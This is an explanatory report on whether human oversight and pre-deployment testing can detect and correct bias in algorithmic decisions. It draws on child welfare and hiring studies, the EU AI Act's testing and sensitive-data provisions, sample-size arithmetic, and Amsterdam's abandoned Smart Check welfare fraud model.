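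The strongest evidence in favour of individual oversight comes from child welfare services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of these decisions. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9%, but it would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

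An earlier study of a child welfare hotline, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), had a similar result. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a miscalculated score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

The 20% figure is a calculation of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, which the county never allowed. A smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions about individual children, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed. Still, these were real decisions by experienced staff over several years, so they are better evidence about working conditions than 12 choices in an online experiment.

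The staff probably did better than the Joint Research Centre's professionals because they could consider what the caller had said, while the professionals saw only the characteristics that the AI had already used. The officers who review air passenger matches, and reject most of them, also have other records to check.

The child welfare staff reduced the racial gap by correcting individual cases, without needing to notice the gap itself. Neither they nor their managers could have known from individual cases that it had shrunk. Researchers discovered this by adding up four years of decisions.

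### Checking the overseers' decisions

Overseers can widen a disparity as well as narrow it, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations document and review overrides, and test the decisions people make with an AI as well as the AI itself. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the experiment, adds that decision-makers should have access to data on their own performance and possible biases.

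Showing recruiters their own results is a good idea, but each recruiter reviews too few candidates for a disparity to show up quickly. A recruiter who reviews 25 men and 25 women a week would need 40 weeks to review 1,000 of each. By then the employer may have changed the tool or the job requirements. Combining the records of 40 recruiters would reveal a disparity within a week, but not which recruiters had contributed to it.

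An employer can at least separate the tool's effect from that of the recruiters as a group. Suppose the tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, and the recruiters then select 310 men and 220 women. Their overrides widened the gap from 60 people to 90. If they had selected 290 men and 260 women, they would have narrowed the gap to 30. The employer can make this comparison only if it records both the tool's recommendation and the final decision for every applicant.

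Gaudeul and colleagues also propose that people explain their overrides. Written reasons may help a reviewer spot a rule that recruiters apply unevenly. But they are weaker evidence than the totals, because the professionals in the experiment had little insight into how much the AI had influenced them, and recruiters may be no better at explaining why they overrode it.

### Three links between oversight and fairness

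Lawmakers also have reasons for requiring human oversight that do not depend on spotting a statistical pattern. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, draw three links between oversight and fairness from the research literature:

- **Non-discrimination:** people can counteract bias in an AI system.
- **Accountability:** an AI system cannot be liable for harm, so people or organisations must be able to answer for it.
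- **Empathy:** a person can take account of someone's circumstances, like a teacher who learns that a struggling student is looking after siblings.

Corrêa and colleagues present these as aims, and accept that overseers may detect errors poorly even with enough training, authority and time. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the three aims. The provider chooses the oversight measures but may know little about where customers will use the system, and the Act does not require providers and customers to work together before first use. It does not guarantee overseers enough time. It also does not address the risk that people will treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation's content.

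These findings support only a narrower link between human oversight and non-discrimination. The child welfare evidence suggests that experienced people with independent information can correct individual decisions and so reduce a disparity. The hiring experiments give little support to the broader idea that adding a person will counteract bias. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that employers could have overseers assess a case before they see the AI's output. This might limit the AI's influence on a recruiter, but it would not change the recruiter's own preferences or help anyone see the difference between 30% and 24%.

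The experiments do not refute the link between oversight and accountability, because accountability does not depend on how well overseers detect bias. But they make it harder to justify holding the recruiter responsible. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only if they know enough about the risk, and a recruiter with 50 files cannot know about a small disparity between groups. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Corrêa and colleagues share this concern, calling the appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Employers and vendors can already be liable as legal persons, and they are the ones who can collect the totals needed to detect such a disparity.

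Empathy is the least tested of the three. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they were better than an AI at judging personal qualities and individual situations, but the experiment did not test this. The child welfare staff's attention to the whole situation is more encouraging. Hearing an applicant's circumstances may also be worthwhile for its own sake, even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

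But the freedom to consider circumstances also allows favouritism. A recruiter may find it easier to excuse a career break in someone whose life resembles their own, and the professionals in the experiment tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Suppose recruiters excuse career breaks for 40 of 100 German applicants and 20 of 100 Italians with similar histories. Each decision might look like kindness, and only the totals would show that recruiters excused Germans twice as often.

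## Can oversight find bias before a system is deployed?

Testing before deployment can reveal a gap between groups that no recruiter would notice in individual files. But the tester needs to know which group each person belongs to, have enough cases and choose a measure of fairness. A system that passes may still be biased in use, as Amsterdam found in 2023 with a model for spotting incorrect welfare applications.

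### Does testing count as oversight?

The AI Act treats testing as separate from human oversight. Article 14 covers the oversight of systems in use, while other articles cover testing and data checks. The European standards bodies make the same division, with separate drafts for human oversight (prEN 18229-3) and the management of bias (prEN 18283), according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

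Other texts use "oversight" more broadly. In paragraph 51, UNESCO calls for "oversight mechanisms" and for tests before release. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's treaty lists bias detection tools among oversight measures, and the European expert group's human-on-the-loop approach extends to the design stage.

Oversight requires the power to intervene, so a bias test is part of oversight if someone can act on the results. For example, a vendor's data scientist may find that the ranking tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, and have the power to hold back the release until someone explains the gap. If the vendor may ignore the result, as developers may under the G7's code, the test is at best a weak form of oversight.

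### Duties before deployment

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. The provider must test the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The vendor of the ranking tool might decide that no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Setting this limit before testing stops the vendor from choosing one to fit the results. But the vendor still chooses the limit, and the Act requires only that the limit suit the system's purpose.

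Article 10 covers the data used to train and test the system. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. For example, a vendor that trained its tool on applicants to Dutch banks would have to consider whether it suits Polish warehouses.

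Read literally, points (f) and (g) are about data sets, and a vendor could examine those without calculating the finished tool's selection rates. Skipping that calculation would be a mistake, because a model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still mark down applicants for career breaks, which women take more often. The tests under Article 9 should reveal this if the vendor includes selection or error rates by group among its metrics.

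Both articles bind the provider, and they apply to new recruitment tools from December 2027. An employer that buys such a tool has no matching duty to test it. If a public agency assesses the tool's effects under Article 27, the assessment does not have to include any calculations.

UNESCO and the Council of Europe ask for testing in more general terms. Under UNESCO's paragraph 51, developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them, if necessary in real-world conditions. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. Where appropriate, these must include testing before first use and again after a significant modification, and must consider the views of people whose rights may be affected. States must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Neither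 text requires tests to compare groups, so a state could comply by requiring only accuracy tests.

Organisations often don't look for bias unless they have to. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) also found pervasive gaps in how researchers identified, discussed and reported bias in 35 Dutch public health studies that used machine learning.

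### Finding ethnic bias without data on ethnicity

A vendor can usually compare a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women, because employers tend to know an applicant's sex. Comparing ethnic groups is harder, because the GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data and prohibits organisations from processing it unless an exception applies. Without that data, a vendor can't calculate the rates. Leaving ethnicity out of the tool's inputs doesn't rule out bias, since an address, a school or a list of languages can reveal an applicant's ethnicity.

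A paired test, which an equality body might request, can check for bias without information about any real person's ethnicity. Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool submits 500 CVs twice, once with a typical German name and once with a typical Turkish one. In 30 cases the tool selects only the German version, and in 10 only the Turkish one. If names made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A paired test can therefore detect fairly small effects with few cases.

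A test that compares two versions of a CV detects only the effect of what the tester changes. If the tool marks down a school that many Turkish Germans attended, both versions of a CV listing that school lose the same number of points, and the test misses the bias. Finding that kind of bias requires testing the tool on real applicants whose ethnic origin is known.

Testers can also use a substitute for ethnicity such as nationality, as Amsterdam did. Nationality is not in itself a special category of data, but it is an imprecise guide to ethnicity, because a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch. Guessing ethnicity from surnames also produces errors, and EU law treats data that indirectly reveal ethnic origin as sensitive too. Asking applicants to volunteer their ethnicity avoids the guesswork, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

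### What Article 4a permits

The original AI Act contained an exception for this problem, but only providers of high-risk systems could use it. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it. The new text distinguishes between two groups (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*).

- **Providers of high-risk systems** may process special categories of data to the extent strictly necessary for the bias detection and correction that Article 10 requires of them.
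- **Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model,** may do so where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to have the harmful effects listed in Article 10.

An employer can therefore now use the exception to test the ranking tool on its own applicants. It has to meet six conditions, which are the same for everyone:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
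2. The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. It strictly controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
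6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's ordinary rules. The first means that a vendor should consider a paired test before it asks anyone about their ethnic origin. If the vendor suspects that the tool is penalising certain schools, it can explain in its records why a paired test would not be enough to confirm this.

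The fourth condition is awkward for recruitment software because the employer has the applicants' data and the vendor has the model. Read literally, it bars the employer from sending data on ethnicity to the vendor or an outside auditor. The employer could instead run the vendor's test itself and send back only the totals. Lighthouse Reports used this method in Amsterdam, where its journalists designed the tests and the city ran them on its own records and returned aggregate results. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier data. Still, they got a detailed view of the model without seeing anyone's file.

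The fifth condition makes it harder to retest a system. An employer that deletes its data after correcting a bias will have to collect new data if an update brings the bias back. The employer could argue that a bias is not "corrected" until it has monitored the repaired tool for a while, but the article doesn't specify how long.

Article 4a permits testing for bias but does not require it. Its second paragraph states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. That statement does not cover the first paragraph, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page shows that the duty to examine data remains in Article 10. The vendor of a high-risk tool must therefore look for bias, and may use sensitive data if it has to. The Act lets the employer choose whether to look. Some employers will prefer not to, since a rejected applicant could use a documented gap as evidence in court.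 But not knowing about bias is no defence to a claim of indirect discrimination, and an employer that never tested its tool will find it harder to justify.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the test for using sensitive data to detect bias from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the aim in a joint opinion in January 2026, but worried that companies could use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data. They wanted the stricter test restored and the wider permission to use such data limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm.

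Lawmakers largely agreed, and the final text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs and limits the wider permission to biases with one of the listed effects. But "a negative impact on fundamental rights" is still a broad category that could cover most software that makes decisions about people. Under Article 4a, a company also judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, without prior approval, so a data protection authority will often learn of a mistake only afterwards.

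### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the ranking tool really does select 30% of men and 24% of women. The vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on a normal curve, and the number of people needed in each group is approximately

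(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 855.

A slightly more exact formula gives about 860 people in each group, or 1,720 in all. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so the vendor would need about 3,550 people in each group to tell 30% from 27%.

Bias is harder to detect when it affects a small minority. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, and the tool selects 24% of that group and 30% of everyone else, the vendor needs roughly 9,000 applications, about 450 of them from the minority, to detect the gap reliably. With 1,000 applications, only 50 would come from the minority, and the tool would be expected to select 12 of them instead of 15. A test that small would detect the gap less than one time in five. The vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference", but customers would learn very little from that about whether the tool is biased.

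The difficulty grows when characteristics combine. Women from that minority might make up 2.5% of applicants, and detecting the same gap for them would take about 18,000 applications. Checking sex and ethnic origin separately is no substitute. In this example, each of the four groups has 1,000 applicants:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 24% | 30% | 27% |
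| Ethnic minority | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Both | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Minority women do worse than both minority men and majority women, even though separate tests by sex and by ethnic origin find no gap.

A vendor could test every combination, but two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands already make 30. If the vendor compared each combination with everyone else and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it could expect one or two false alarms from a tool with no bias. A stricter threshold would reduce them but require still more applicants. In practice the vendor has to choose a few combinations in advance, and people who know the groups can help choose them.

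### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few organisations have tested a system for bias as thoroughly as Amsterdam, or disclosed as much about the results. The city began designing its Smart Check model in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

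When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. In more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

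The model gave each application a score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those above 0.56. City staff chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual characteristics. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in past caseworkers' decisions.

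#### The clients' council objects

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that presents the city's research, the council objected to the use of birth year as a risk factor, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

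The council found a possible source of discrimination just by reading the list of inputs, before the main test for bias. The city removed age and several other variables but continued with the project, which the council had no power to stop. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it.

#### The first test and the choice of measure

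In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

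The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to send women and Dutch citizens for needless investigation.

Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
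| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because staff had labelled the two groups at different rates. The figures imply that they had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data to be worth investigating. That difference might be real, or it might come from how caseworkers applied the label, which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

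Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That aim is defensible, but achieving it would not have treated blameless people equally. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7%, applicants who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged if they were not Dutch, compared with 26% if they were.

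When the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't equalise all the common error rates at once. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that making a model fairer on one measure will always make it less fair on another. Someone still has to decide which error matters most, and a statistician has no special authority to do that.

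#### The correction

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among people who had not needed investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

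The city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that this gap widened after the correction. The city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in early 2023 that the correction did not guarantee fairness for people who belonged to several groups, such as women with a migration background. His concern seems justified given the sample sizes above, because the city could hardly have checked many such combinations with a few thousand cases.

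#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The staff had training and written instructions on automation bias, but each of them dealt with individual applications and none could see the overall pattern.

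That pattern had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were justified about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

The city gives a milder account. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, but both accounts of its bias may be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 112 men (14%) and 136 women (17%), a relative difference close to the reported one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. An analyst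 could then accurately report both that the model wrongly flagged women more often and that the result was inconclusive.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The elected city council, which had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

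Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the investigation that going back was also a decision, since the old process had its own biases. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. Stopping the model was reasonable, because it had not proved better than the people it was meant to replace. But to know whether applicants are better off, the city would need to test its caseworkers as carefully as it tested the model.

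The public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists it as out of use. But the entry is still misleading because it includes a claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What appears only in use

Some of the problems in Amsterdam were visible in advance. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such a sample will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the over-flagging by raising the threshold, but it found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

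One possible reason is that people who applied in mid-2023 differed from those in the first test, who applied in 2021 and early 2022, in ways that affected the model's results. The ranking tool could have the same problem if a vendor tested it on applicants to large companies and then sold it to small ones. Testing on recent cases from the place where the system will operate reduces this risk, but future applicants may still differ from those tested.

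The people who use a system also change its effects. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals applied their own preferences whether the AI was fair or not. In Amsterdam, staff decided which flags were justified, so if they became stricter with one group, the measured bias would change even if the model did not. A vendor can observe typical recruiters in a trial, but not the workload and habits of every future customer.

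Bias from feedback takes longest to appear. Article 10 specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as can happen with welfare checks. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 recipients, 5% of whom have made a mistake. The city checks 200 people at random in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 10 mistakes and 5. If it then divides next year's checks according to the number of mistakes found, the first district will again get twice as many, although the districts are identical. A careful analyst would notice that the rate is 5% in both, but a model trained only on a list of detected mistakes could not, because the list doesn't show how many people were checked.

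A test on old data can't show such a cycle, because the system has not yet influenced anything. The vendor can simulate the cycle, and the city can check some people at random every year so that its data do not depend entirely on the model's earlier selections.

A useful middle step is a trial in which the system scores current applications, but people decide them in the usual way and nobody acts on the scores. Amsterdam did something similar with its first model. If the city had repeated this with the corrected model on new applications, it might have found the reversal before investigating anyone on the basis of the model's scores.

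However, as the sample size calculation predicts, a small trial of 1,600 cases leaves it uncertain whether the system is biased. Waiting for 9,000 cases could expose thousands of people to a biased system. Amsterdam stopped because it could not show that the model was free of discrimination, but a company with the same figures might have continued because nobody had shown that the model discriminated. Whoever runs the trial should therefore decide beforehand what to do if the result is unclear.

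### The draft standard on bias

A harmonised standard could answer some of these questions for vendors. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* page says the Commission requested one on bias, prEN 18283, to support the Act's rules on data. A draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to support Article 9 and was open for public comment until the end of July 2026.

The bias standard is running later. Its drafters held a workshop in January 2026 and hoped to send a text to the Commission by 15 June, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). ETUC takes part in the work and proposed extra guidance on reducing bias after seeing a draft in March. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) project page dates the draft standard November 2026. The drafters must still address public comments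 on it before they can finish.

The draft covers bias in data and bias from a model's design, so it should close the gap left by a literal reading of Article 10. But DIN describes its subject as bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification. If an employer specifies that the ranking tool should penalise career breaks, the resulting difference between men and women is arguably part of the specification, but it could still be indirect discrimination, which does not depend on what the employer wanted. The summary does add "in the context of the AI Act", and the final text may make clear that no specification can excuse unlawful discrimination.

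A 2024 international technical specification covers the treatment of unwanted bias, and a European document is based on it, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of European standards bodies, stresses that neither is a full standard. The article also questions whether it is feasible or legitimate to use technical standards to settle matters of fundamental rights.

Standards bodies are well placed to specify how many cases a test needs or how to report results for small groups. They have a weaker claim to decide whether a city should equalise the rate of needless investigations across all applicants or only across those who did nothing wrong. A standard could leave that choice to the organisation but require it to publish the measure it chose, its reasons and the results on the measures it rejected. Amsterdam's Participation Council could have used that information in March 2022,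 two months before the city ran its first test.
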